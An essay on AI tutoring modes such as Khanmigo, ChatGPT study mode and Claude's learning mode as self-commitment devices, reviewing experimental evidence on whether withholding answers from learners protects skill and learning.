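Khanmigo has no separate study mode because the whole product works like one. Khan Academy presents it as a tutor that challenges students to solve problems without giving them direct answers. Khanmigo lacks the off switch that is study mode's weakest part, so a student who wants a finished solution has to use another tool.

Keeping an AI tutor from giving away answers takes continuous work, even when the product is built only for tutoring. From October 2025 to April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 product tests on Khanmigo, covering more than 15 million tutoring conversations. Each test compared a changed version with the existing one. Khan Academy generally adopted a change if it estimated a greater than 95% chance that the new version was better and if no safeguard measure got worse. One of those measures was how often Khanmigo gave the answer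 away before the student had submitted a response.

Khanmigo has a separate component that checks the mathematics in the background so that the tutor does not mislead students. This component used to work out the remaining steps to the solution as well as check what the student had done. In one of these tests, Khan Academy restricted it to the steps the student had already completed. Khanmigo then gave away the answer half as often, and the accuracy of its mathematics held steady. It probably gave away fewer answers because it no longer had the full solution in front of it. Khan Academy reports the improvement only as a proportion, so it is hard to say how often Khanmigo still gives away answers.

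The restriction on the checker suggests that a designer can build a study mode with a model that doesn't have the solution, rather than giving the model the solution and instructing it to withhold it. This would be harder with ChatGPT, which can usually write the code for a first programming course on request.

Withholding answers also fails if students don't talk to the tutor. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes that the first version of Khanmigo changed learning less than many had hoped, because students had to recognize when they needed help and know how to ask for it. The newer version is built into the practice problems and prompts students to explain how they arrived at an answer, though they can still decline. Khan says the company had to make "productive struggle harder to sidestep". Because the software now starts some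 of the conversations, it should help people who put off asking as well as those who ask for too much.

Parents and teachers can turn Khanmigo off, but these controls don't change its rule about answers. Parents can switch it on or off for a child's account, as Khan Academy's *How do I enable or disable Khanmigo on my child's account?* explains. Khan Academy's *How do I disable or turn off Khanmigo for my students?* describes focus mode, which lets teachers disable it for a whole class or for selected students for up to four hours. Students see a notice that their teacher has turned the tutor off, and it comes back when the time runs out or the teacher ends the period early. Within Khanmigo, this is a hard restriction with a fixed end, like the one on Ulysses' ship, but the students did not choose it. At home it might backfire, because a student who can't use a tutor that gives hints may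 turn to a chatbot that gives answers.

An adult in the United States can buy a monthly or yearly Khanmigo subscription for herself. Unlike a deposit that she would lose by giving in, the subscription fee gives her no new reason to resist using ChatGPT, because Khan Academy keeps the money whichever tool she uses.

### Claude's learning mode, and leaving part of the work to the user

Anthropic's version began in universities. *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) announced a learning mode that guides a student's reasoning instead of providing answers, along with campus-wide access at institutions such as Northeastern University and the London School of Economics. *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study*, Salman's guide for Northeastern students, contrasts the mode's Socratic questions with an ordinary chat, where a student gets a response but misses the understanding that comes from working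 through the problem.

Anthropic later opened the mode to all Claude users, who selected "Learning" from a menu of styles. This confused Wonder Tools' reviewer at first because the other styles were ways of writing. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* notes that users could turn it off at any time. It had a small advantage over study mode because it also worked inside Claude's version of projects, so a student could keep her course materials and the questioning together. In 2026 Anthropic's help centre carried a notice titled *Styles are moving to skills*, so a student who wants the Learning style may have to look for it elsewhere.

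Anthropic's more original idea is in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In a setting also called "Learning", Claude writes most of a program but occasionally stops, marks a gap with a "#TODO" comment and asks the user to write the missing five to ten lines. The "Explanatory" setting withholds nothing and adds summaries of why Claude made its choices. The user can switch between them, or back to the default, with one command.

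The gaps reduce Thursday's effort, as a good hint does, while a lock makes giving in harder. The gaps add a third option to the student's invented figures, in which she writes only the marked lines. We can assume that this takes effort worth 1 and brings later benefits worth 4.5, because she learns less than she would alone but more than nothing.

| | Working alone | Writing the marked lines | Taking the answer |
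|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 | 0.5 × (4.5 − 1) = 1.75 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| On Thursday | −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 | −1 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 1.25 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

On Sunday she would still rather write the whole program. On Thursday she won't do that, but she will write the marked lines, even without a penalty. The plan is second-best, but she will follow it, which is what Strotz recommended to people who cannot precommit. The result depends on the figures. If the lines Claude leaves out are trivial, she learns little from them and might as well take the whole answer.

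### Which of these tools bind anyone?

| Arrangement | Who turns it on | Who can turn it off | What that takes | Where an answer remains available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study mode, adult user | The user, in a given chat | The user | One keystroke | The same chat, once the mode is off |
| ChatGPT study mode as a default for a linked teenager | A parent | The parent; the teenager can unlink the accounts | Changing a setting; unlinking sends the parent a notice | Old chats, GPTs and Projects |
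| ChatGPT study mode required by a school | An administrator | The administrator | A request and a wait | GPTs and Projects |
| Claude's learning mode | The user | The user | A menu choice | An ordinary Claude chat |
| "Learning" in Claude Code | The user | The user | One command | The default setting |
| Khanmigo | Khan Academy, for everyone | Nobody who uses it | Leaving for another tool | Any ordinary chatbot |

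For an adult, study mode and Claude's learning mode barely qualify as commitment devices. A student can still get the answer with one extra keystroke or menu choice, though study mode also shows her a reminder that may briefly embarrass her. A smoker who tells her friends she is quitting has bound herself more tightly, because her friends will remember, whereas nobody hears about it when a student turns the mode off. These modes are better described as teaching styles that a user can select. They may be very good ones, and they may be enough for a student who merely forgets her intentions.

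Khanmigo is a somewhat better commitment device because a student has to leave the exercise and open another program to get the answer. But copying a problem into ChatGPT takes perhaps half a minute, far less than the hour or so of frustrating work that the student's penalty had to match. That delay would probably stop only a student with a slight bias towards the present.

Of the controls in the table, only those for parents and schools really constrain the learner. They either take the decision away from her or let another person know what she decides. But whoever holds the setting usually also chose to use it, so in most cases the learner did not ask for it beforehand. A teenager who asks a parent to turn it on is the exception. An adult could make a similar arrangement outside the software, for instance by giving a friend the password to an account, but the study modes would not help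 her do so.

### Rules that users write themselves

An adult who finds these products too lenient can write her own rule. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let users save instructions that apply to new chats, so the student could put her Sunday message there. Unlike study mode, this wouldn't require her to choose hints again on Thursday.

She can also fit the rule to her own purposes. A good version would name the course and say that the chatbot may explain error messages and give hints but must not write code for the assignments. It would tell the chatbot to refuse if she asks for that code before the rule ends on Sunday evening. If she thinks a program that still crashes at midnight before a deadline justifies getting help, she can write that exception into the rule now. No company could write it for her, since it depends on how much the exercise matters to her and on the consequences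 of submitting it late.

She might also borrow an idea from Claude Code and ask for a program with the important lines missing. The rule "Leave every loop for me to write" still lets the chatbot give her plenty of help, so she has less reason to break it. It is also easier to follow than "Give only hints", because a generous hint about a short function can give away the whole function.

The student's rule, like study mode, is text that accompanies the conversation, so she should expect the same kind of lapses. OpenAI had specialists to draft study mode's instructions and feedback from many students to improve them, while she has one attempt on a Sunday evening. But her rule records that she foresaw the later request and what she wanted done about it, which study mode's instructions could not include. On Thursday, a chatbot that considers only her latest message will treat it as a plain request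 for code, while one that also considers the saved rule has reason to hesitate.

The products consistently resolve such conflicts in favor of whoever controls the setting. Users can override their own settings immediately by pressing a key, but not settings that someone else controls. A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's can ask ChatGPT which controls apply to her, but she can't change them by asking. Parents can change many of the settings by asking ChatGPT and then confirming the change, but they have to use the settings menu to change study hours and quiet hours.

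That exception would help the student because it separates the rule from the conversation in which someone is likely to argue about it. Her own rule lacks this protection. When she argues with the chatbot on Thursday, she can say that the course is over, that her instructor has allowed full solutions, or that midnight has passed, and the chatbot may have to take her word for it. If it does refuse, she can quickly delete the rule.

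A written rule is therefore a soft device as well, unless another person is involved. The contracts in the Python course at least had an instructor who would read the students' reflections. The student could do something similar by sending a classmate a copy of her rule on Sunday and promising to show them the chat on Friday. The chatbot would still do the refusing, but if she overruled it, she would have to explain why to her classmate.

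## Does withholding answers keep skills intact?

The student has little reason to bind herself to hints unless she learns much more from writing a program than from reading a finished one.

Psychologists were studying how much help to give learners long before chatbots existed. In 2007 Koedinger and Aleven called the problem the assistance dilemma. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trade-off in which too little help can leave a student stuck, while too much can replace the thinking she needs to do to learn. A student who spends an evening hunting for the misspelled variable that crashed her program learns little about loops, but she gets no practice in writing a loop if the chatbot writes it for her.

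Too little help can greatly reduce learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics. Those who had help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those who had no help improved by 1.85%. A learner who gave up all help to protect her skill could therefore end up less skilled. Most of the evidence on AI concerns a narrower restriction, in which the AI withholds answers but still gives help.

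### A hint-giving tutor in a Turkish high school

Later studies of AI and learning often cite *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, which describes a randomized trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025. In each session, students worked on practice problems in mathematics that reviewed material their teachers had already covered, then took an exam alone, without notes or AI.

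During practice, all students could use the textbook and course notes. The control group had nothing else. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window similar to ChatGPT and built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions, written with teachers' input, to guide students with hints instead of giving them answers.

| Group | Practice problems, compared with control | Exam without help, compared with control |
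|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

These percentages are relative. If the control group had averaged 60 points on the exam, a 17% drop would put the GPT Base group at about 50.

Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but they did no better on the exam than classmates with a textbook. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the business school's own account, calls the tutor group's practice results "astonishing", but those results evidently reflected the tutor's help as well as the students' own ability.

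How much a learner benefits from a tutor that withholds answers depends on what she would otherwise do. The student in the programming course expects to take finished solutions if nothing stops her, so her alternative to hints resembles GPT Base, and the trial suggests that hints would spare her a real loss. A classmate who would otherwise work through the textbook has no such loss to avoid, and nothing in the trial suggests that hints would improve her exam result, though they may make her practice problems easier to get through.

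The trial also doesn't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers. GPT Tutor used the teachers' advice, so its hints may have been better than anything GPT Base offered. A student who tells a chatbot to give only hints doesn't get the benefit of that advice.

Bastani and colleagues found that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but did not think they had learned less as a result. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on people to bind themselves, because even someone who predicts her own willpower correctly will see no need for a commitment if she does not notice that she is learning less.

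### Losing the AI after fifteen minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, everyone got twelve fraction problems. People in the AI group had a chat window running GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test.

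Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as giving up. The groups' results on the final three problems were as follows.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
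| Fractions, second | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because the analysis left out many of the weakest people in the control group but kept most of the weakest in the AI group. Liu and colleagues wanted only participants who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But anyone in the AI group could solve three by copying the AI's answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

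By a rough calculation, if none of the excluded people would have solved any of the final problems, including them would bring the average to 0.54 for the control group and 0.55 for the AI group, and the gap would vanish. That assumption is extreme, but the first experiment alone cannot rule out that most of its effect came from the exclusions.

Liu and colleagues recognized this flaw and fixed it in the second experiment. They gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and used those to decide whom to exclude, which removed similar shares of the two groups (11.7% and 12.9%). The gap in solve rates shrank from 0.17 to 0.06 but remained statistically significant. It also remained among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker for fractions than for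 reading.

None of the three experiments included a chatbot that gave only hints. The closest evidence comes from the second experiment, which ended by asking people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%.

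The people who asked for hints chose for themselves how to use the AI, so their results don't show that hints protected them. The 12% who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89% of the final problems, well above the control group, although neither group had received any help from AI. Those who ignored the AI must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, a difference that had not shown up on the three easy problems. The people who asked for hints may have differed in the same way from those who asked for answers.

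Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder afterwards. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the student's problem would get worse over time. If a few evenings of ready answers made Thursday's effort feel like 7 to her instead of 6, the penalty needed to keep her working would rise from 2 to 3. Liu and colleagues also doubt that tools such as Socratic tutors can help more than slightly while tools that tempt people to hand over their work remain so widely available.

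### Experiments in which open access helped

Before collecting data for *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) registered a prediction that restricting access to an AI tutor would help students learn. They had 334 university students in Berlin study an economics textbook for 25 minutes and then take a test without it. One group read alone, another could question an AI tutor the whole time, and a third got the tutor only after ten minutes of reading.

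The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. A student in the middle of a group who gains 0.2 standard deviations overtakes about 8 of every 100 members. Students with open access to the tutor scored 0.34 standard deviations above those who read alone. Students with delayed access scored only 0.13 above them, which could easily be chance. The prediction therefore failed, and open access beat delayed access by 0.21. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, since a gap at least as large would turn up about 7% of the time if the two modes worked equally well.

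The Berlin study delayed students' access to the tutor but did not restrict what it would say. Students who waited had the same tutor for 15 minutes instead of 25, and they sent it a burst of long prompts as soon as it appeared. The result therefore counts against a rule like "read for ten minutes before asking anything", but it is little evidence about giving hints instead of answers. The students also had no assignment that the AI could have completed for them.

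Fischer and colleagues found that the gains from AI went mainly to students who knew less at the start and to those who reported less procrastination and less interest in distractions. People usually bind themselves because they procrastinate or give in to distractions, so they may gain less from open access than the average student.

The other favourable result concerns ordinary ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned students to a room where AI was allowed or one where it was forbidden. Everyone then took a short test without help. Students allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%.

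A week later, Contractor and Reyes gave the students another, unannounced test. The students who had been allowed AI were still ahead, by 3.9 points, though the statistical evidence for this is about as weak as for the Berlin difference. The July 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* put the lead at 6.7 points on the first test and 5.1 points a week later, so the October revision increased the first figure and reduced the second.

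Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating, because students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for roughly a fifth of the gain. They saw no violations on the delayed test.

They also compared their result with 14 other studies, in which AI raised learning by 0.19 standard deviations on average, so experiments do not usually find harm. But many of those studies used tools that researchers had restricted or customized, so the average does not show that open access is better than a hint-giving tutor. UMass Amherst reports a much smaller comparison between two of its class sections. One section of 29 students received encouragement and guidance to use AI, and the other, with 28 students, could not use it. Exam scores showed no measurable difference, but a comparison with so few students could detect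 only a large one.

### Programs and proofs

The results in the student's own subject are less encouraging for open access. Contractor and Reyes summarize an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without it. Within this group, those who asked the assistant to explain the code it generated did better than those who delegated the work or repeatedly asked it to fix errors.

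The developers who asked for explanations had already received the code. If the explanations helped them, the student might learn something even on a Thursday when she gives in, as long as she has the chatbot explain the solution afterwards. But these developers chose how to use the assistant, just as Liu's participants did, so they may simply have cared more about learning the library.

A trial by Bassner and colleagues (2026) is closer to the choice the student faces. It compared Iris, a programming tutor that gives hints, with unrestricted ChatGPT and with no AI during a 90-minute exercise. According to Chen and colleagues, both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither gained significantly more knowledge or understood code significantly better than the group without AI. Hints had no detectable advantage over answers. ChatGPT also did no detectable harm in those 90 minutes, so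 the hints had little harm to prevent.

Chen and colleagues ran their own study in a university course on writing mathematical proofs. They gave 75 students early access to an AI system and made 78 others wait until after the next exam. The early-access group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the exam, which everyone took without AI, they scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, with uncertainty ranging from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 points higher. The better homework did not lead to better exam results, and the study does not establish whether the AI did any harm.

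One of the system's two parts was a chatbot instructed to avoid final answers and complete proof steps, and to reply with questions and partial hints instead. In an example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a student ignores the chatbot's questions and replies that he doesn't know and wants to be told. The chatbot gives him the next step. He then demands the answer, and it gives him the factorization that the proof depends on. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models may be better at withholding answers. But like study modes, it relied on written instructions to withhold them, and some students got around those instructions just by insisting.

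The other part of the system gave feedback on homework, and students had to submit their own attempt at the proof before it would comment. Once everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot 100 more messages scored about 3 points lower on the following exam, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for earlier exam scores and confidence. Using the feedback tool was not linked to lower scores. Struggling students probably ask for more help, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores. Still, the student could adopt the feedback tool's rule by telling her chatbot to refuse any help with a function until she has pasted in her own attempt.

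Hints can also be wrong. One student in the course tried to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks, but his method left out hands in which two of the other cards shared a rank. The chatbot told him instead that he was counting some hands more than once. A learner who sees only hints depends on their accuracy more than one who can check them against a full solution.

### Direct tests of withholding

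Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments in which researchers gave learners the same AI but randomly steered some of them towards using it for learning. Two are those of Bastani and Bassner. The other four, all from 2026, are by Hou and colleagues, Kreijkes and colleagues, Franco and colleagues, and Gallegos. The differences below are on tests that learners took afterwards.

| Experiment | What the steered group had | Difference, in standard deviations |
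|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | A tutor that withheld answers | +0.18 |
| Bassner and colleagues | A hint-giving programming tutor | No clear difference |
| Hou and colleagues | A set sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Gallegos | Written guidance on using AI | +0.22 |
| Franco and colleagues | Written guidance on using AI | No gain in exam scores |

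Four of the six trials found a benefit, which is fairly good evidence that learners can get more from the same AI if someone influences how they use it. The evidence for withholding answers is weaker, because only the trials with GPT Tutor and Iris restricted them, and their results conflict. In the other four, learners could still get whatever they asked for. Franco and colleagues found that written guidance made students paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores, so changing how learners behave does not always improve their results.

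The commercial study modes have had much less testing of this kind. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial that OpenAI ran with more than 300 college students. The students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics in sessions of about 40 minutes. Some used one of two versions of study mode, while the control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off.

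Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. Their neuroscience scores were also higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced how long some of them studied. OpenAI counted everyone offered study mode, including those who hardly used it, which is the right way to estimate the effect of making it available.

These are early results from the company that sells the product. Nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the results lack the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to bind herself. The gain in microeconomics shows that studying with this AI can be better than studying with a search engine, but not that withholding answers contributed to the gain. The Berlin and Middlebury students gained from AI that withheld nothing. To find out whether withholding answers helps, OpenAI would have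 to compare study mode with the same model in its ordinary setting and test both groups without AI.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the AI could do in place of the learner. In the Turkish school, students practised solving problems like those on the exam, and GPT Base could solve the practice problems for them. In Berlin, students practised by reading, and the tutor could not answer the test questions for them because nobody had seen those questions yet. The Middlebury students could have had ChatGPT write their essays, but the tests covered facts and concepts, which a student can also learn by reading an explanation. A programming assignment is much more like the Turkish case, because the student wants to be able to write programs and a finished program replaces that practice.

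Time spent studying may matter just as much. In the laboratory studies in Berlin and Middlebury, everyone had the same period to study, and most of the Middlebury students used all of it. At home, a student who gets an answer in a minute can stop studying. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated the effects of AI by comparing students who started using it at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but within six months, scores on monthly exams without AI fell by 20%.

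These students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who took it up may have been heading for lower scores anyway. But according to Contractor and Reyes, the losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well on exams. If the lost study time is the main cause, a rule about time could protect the student just as well as a rule about answers. She could let the chatbot explain whatever she asks about, as long as she spends her usual three hours on the assignment.

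The experiments also gave people different reasons to learn. Fischer and colleagues paid €0.25 for each correct answer, and the Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for theirs. Both groups knew a test was coming. Liu's participants got the same pay whatever they did and had no warning that they would lose the AI, so asking for answers was a sensible way to finish a dull task. But incentives cannot be the whole explanation. The Turkish students took an exam after each practice session and still copied solutions, perhaps because they did not realize copying was hurting them.

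The evidence on prior knowledge is mixed. In Berlin, the students who knew least gained most from AI, but in the July version of the Middlebury paper, gains were larger for students with higher grades and admission test scores. Beginners may have more to gain from explanations but be less able to tell which parts of the work they need to do themselves.

The most consistent pattern across the studies is that results varied with how people used the AI, but this pattern is also the most open to the objection about self-selection. At Middlebury, students who had used ChatGPT mainly for explanations were still about 0.24 standard deviations ahead of the control group a week later. Students who had used it to do the work submitted much better essays at first, but their advantage was gone the following week, when everyone wrote without AI. Only 9% of the AI users were in this second group, so it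 can't have included more than a handful of people.

The timing of the test could change the conclusion about hints. In the Turkish school, Liu's experiments and Berlin, the test came right after practice, whereas the student's final exam is weeks away. Strömberg and colleagues found that the full losses of 18% and 24% on high-stakes entrance exams appeared only after about two years. If harm from answers builds up like this, a 90-minute trial such as Bassner's would miss it, and hints would look less useful than they are. The protection GPT Tutor gave on the day of the test might also have faded by the end of term.

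These explanations are plausible, but one review of many studies does not support all of them. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) found no significant difference in AI's effects between types of learning task or between shorter and longer periods of use. The studies it pooled differ in so many ways that a real influence can easily stay hidden. Still, if the task or the length of use explains the disagreement, experiments that vary only that factor should confirm it, and most of those have not been done.

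### Keeping a skill one already has

Nearly all these studies concern people who are learning something. An experienced programmer who worries about getting rusty also wants to preserve her competence, but she has already done the learning. Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, use the term "never-skilling" for what can happen to trainees, as opposed to the deskilling of people who were once competent. A method that prevents never-skilling may do little against deskilling.

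Liu's participants were unusual because they were adults who could already do simple fractions. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have damaged a skill they had learned at school. The control group had probably warmed up on the practice problems, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had only been copying. The experiments show what happens when someone skips a practice session, not when someone loses a skill over several years.

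The best-known evidence of actual skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at several centres where AI had become a routine part of colonoscopy. Contractor and Reyes describe the results as consistent with deskilling. The study was observational, so other changes at those centres could have produced the same pattern. It also did not test whether doctors who regularly worked without AI would keep their skill, so it supports the worry about enfeeblement without showing that a restriction would prevent it.

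Experienced people do not always lose ability when they work with AI. Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior patent lawyers worked better on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. This suggests that an expert who gives up AI to protect her skill might sometimes miss a chance to improve it.

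Bastani and colleagues recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended something close to withholding when it advised pilots to minimize their use of autopilot. The concern was that pilots who rely on it too much could lack the skills they need when it fails. The recommendation shows that the regulator thought manual flying was worth giving up some of autopilot's help, but it does not prove that manual flying keeps those skills intact.

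A proper test would randomly assign experienced people to do some of their work without AI, such as one case in five, and compare their unaided performance with that of colleagues after six months or a year. In medicine, patients might get a worse examination when the AI is off, a problem that doesn't arise with students. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, if that turned out to exercise the same skill.

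Until someone runs such a trial, people have to use their judgment to choose the form of the restriction. Hints suit a person who cannot yet do the task. The experienced programmer already can, so she probably needs occasional practice at the whole task more than she needs hints. She could have the AI refuse all coding help on one small project a month. That would exercise the skill and let her notice if it was slipping, which the students with GPT Base failed to do.

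## Do people take up commitments like this and keep them?

In the trials of hint-giving tutors, researchers decided which students would go without answers. The student with the crashing program has to choose the restriction herself, and keep choosing it as long as she can easily switch it off.

Low take-up and poor adherence can greatly reduce the benefit. Suppose limiting the AI to hints would raise every student's final exam score by 10 points. If a quarter of the class ask for the restriction and half of those keep to it, the class average rises by 10 × ¼ × ½ = 1.25 points. It rises by even less if the students who ask would mostly have done their own work anyway.

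A limited search found no experiment that offered people a way to restrict their own AI help and compared them with people not offered one. The nearest evidence on AI comes from students who wrote rules for themselves and students who could remove a restriction their instructors had set. Much more research covers commitments about studying, phones and online videos.

### Promises about AI

The Python students who wrote contracts for their own AI use came closest to binding themselves. Of 217 students, 211 wrote rules, but they earned course credit for it, so we can't tell how many would have asked for such a contract. Padiyath and colleagues also had no comparison group. They observed that the contract helped mainly students who had no settled way of using AI. A quarter of those who finished the last reflection already had one when they started, and they reported that the contract had not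 changed their thinking. This fits earlier research on if-then plans, such as "if I am stuck for 30 minutes, I will ask for an explanation", which help people more with starting a new behaviour than with changing a habit. The student would therefore do better to make her rule in the first week of the course than after a month of copying solutions.

When removing a restriction takes one click, many students remove it. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 885 students in an introductory course who were given an AI assistant that explained concepts but was instructed not to write code. A "See Solution" button beside the chat lifted this restriction. The students had three short tasks, and their instructors told them they were welcome to use the button. Half of the students (440) pressed it at least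 once, and 122 pressed it on all three tasks.

Some students who never pressed the button said the hints were enough, and others may have asked ChatGPT in another window, where Kapoor and colleagues could not see them, so not pressing it doesn't show that they resisted temptation. Pressing it was not always a lapse, since many students did so after several attempts or to check finished work. But some admitted to laziness, and one asked the instructors not to "give us the option to be lazy", which was a request for a commitment device that the course did not offer.

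Several of these students blamed time pressure for such requests, but those who started on the last day were no more likely to press the button than those who started three days earlier (50% against 54%). Only students who started on the first day were noticeably less likely to press it (35%). However, the tasks counted for just 0.1% of the course grade, so a deadline may matter more when a whole assignment is at stake.

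Noticing overreliance on AI may not be enough to stop it. The business school publication INSEAD Knowledge describes a trial in which some students learning chess could get AI help whenever they wanted and others got it when the system decided. Those with help on demand learned less than half as much. They knew they were relying on the AI too much, unlike the Turkish students who copied solutions without realizing it hurt their learning, but they still used it more and more.

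Few people seem to think of restricting the tool when they want to rely on it less. In the chat-history study by Cheng and colleagues, 19 people intended to ask AI for fewer verdicts. Of these, 16 planned to change how they made decisions, for example by trusting their instincts, and only 3 planned to change how they prompted the AI.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a small test of a bare promise. Researchers asked 50 people taking an online survey to agree to complete it without AI. They suspected none of these people of using AI, compared with 8% of those who took the ordinary survey, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. The student has to keep her promise for a week, much longer than a survey takes, but she has more to gain by keeping it than the survey takers did, since their promise mainly served the researchers.

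### How many people want to be bound

Economists have offered people many other commitments and counted how many accept. Acland and Chow (2025), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, let players of an online game limit their own play. Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2023), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, recruited 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University and encouraged about half to install Pocket Points, an app that gives students points for keeping their phones locked in class. In an online experiment, Ek and Samahita let 409 Americans offer money to have YouTube videos removed from a dull task. Other researchers offered college students a contract that committed them to peer tutoring and charged a penalty if they broke it.

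| What people could choose | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Limits on their own play in an online game | About 25% |
| The phone app | 53% of the students encouraged to install it |
| Paying to remove videos from a task | 40% |
| A tutoring contract with a penalty | 10% |

Only the phone app attracted a majority, and it is the least like a restriction. Students can unlock their phones whenever they like, and they can exchange their points for discounts in shops. About half of the students who used it after the encouragement had already used it before the experiment. Aksoy and colleagues later added the word "incentives" to their subtitle and said the app was "marketed as" a soft commitment device, which seems fair. A chatbot that refused to write code would offer no discounts, so the other figures are probably a better guide to how many people would choose one.

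Some people would rather keep their options open than bind themselves. In an experiment on privacy choices, *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) found that 10% of participants would give up $1 to settle the choice in advance, while 14.4% would give up $1 to leave it until later. A student who isn't sure how hard next week's exercises will be has a good reason to leave the choice until then.

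The few people who accept don't seem to be the ones who most need to, which makes the low take-up matter more. In Texas, 62% of the students who used the app had said their phones distracted them in class or while studying, the same share as among those who ignored it. Impatient students were less likely to use it. The tutoring contract was no more popular among students who were present-biased or who said they tended to procrastinate. The naive people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model would behave this way, since they don't expect to need help. However, short survey questions may also be a poor way to identify present-biased people.

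The experiment with the videos compared what people offered to pay to avoid them with what they lost when the videos were present. Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters for 50 cents a row, first for 15 minutes without videos and then for 15 minutes with them. Between the two sessions, they said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to have the videos removed. A random procedure left 383 participants with the videos, including 136 who had offered money to remove them.

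Judged by lost earnings, 48% of participants had offered too little for commitment and 19% had offered too much. The total loss from under-commitment was nearly five times the loss from over-commitment. By contrast, in Ek and Samahita's earlier experiment with Czech students, many more people offered too much than too little.

The five-to-one figure depends on a correction for practice. Participants got better at the task with practice, which hid some of the harm from the videos. Ek and Samahita estimated this improvement from only the 26 people whose videos had been removed, and subtracted it from everyone else's second score. They had not planned this correction, although some correction is clearly needed. Without it, 16% had offered too little and 29% too much.

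Chance probably also inflates the figure. Because nobody could offer less than nothing, people who offered nothing were counted as offering too little if they happened to do worse in the second round, but as accurate if they happened to do better. Of the 183 people counted as offering too little, 121 had offered nothing. Under-commitment may still be the more common error, but the experiment is weak evidence that it is five times as costly.

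### Chosen restrictions compared with imposed ones

Ek and Samahita also describe an experiment by Marotta and Acquisti (2018) that comes close to the question about AI. Some participants had to use an app that blocked certain social media sites, and others could choose whether to use it. Those who had to use it got more done and earned more. Only a minority of those with a choice used the app, and as a group they did no better. The app may still have helped the people who used it, because a benefit to a minority is hard to detect in a group average.

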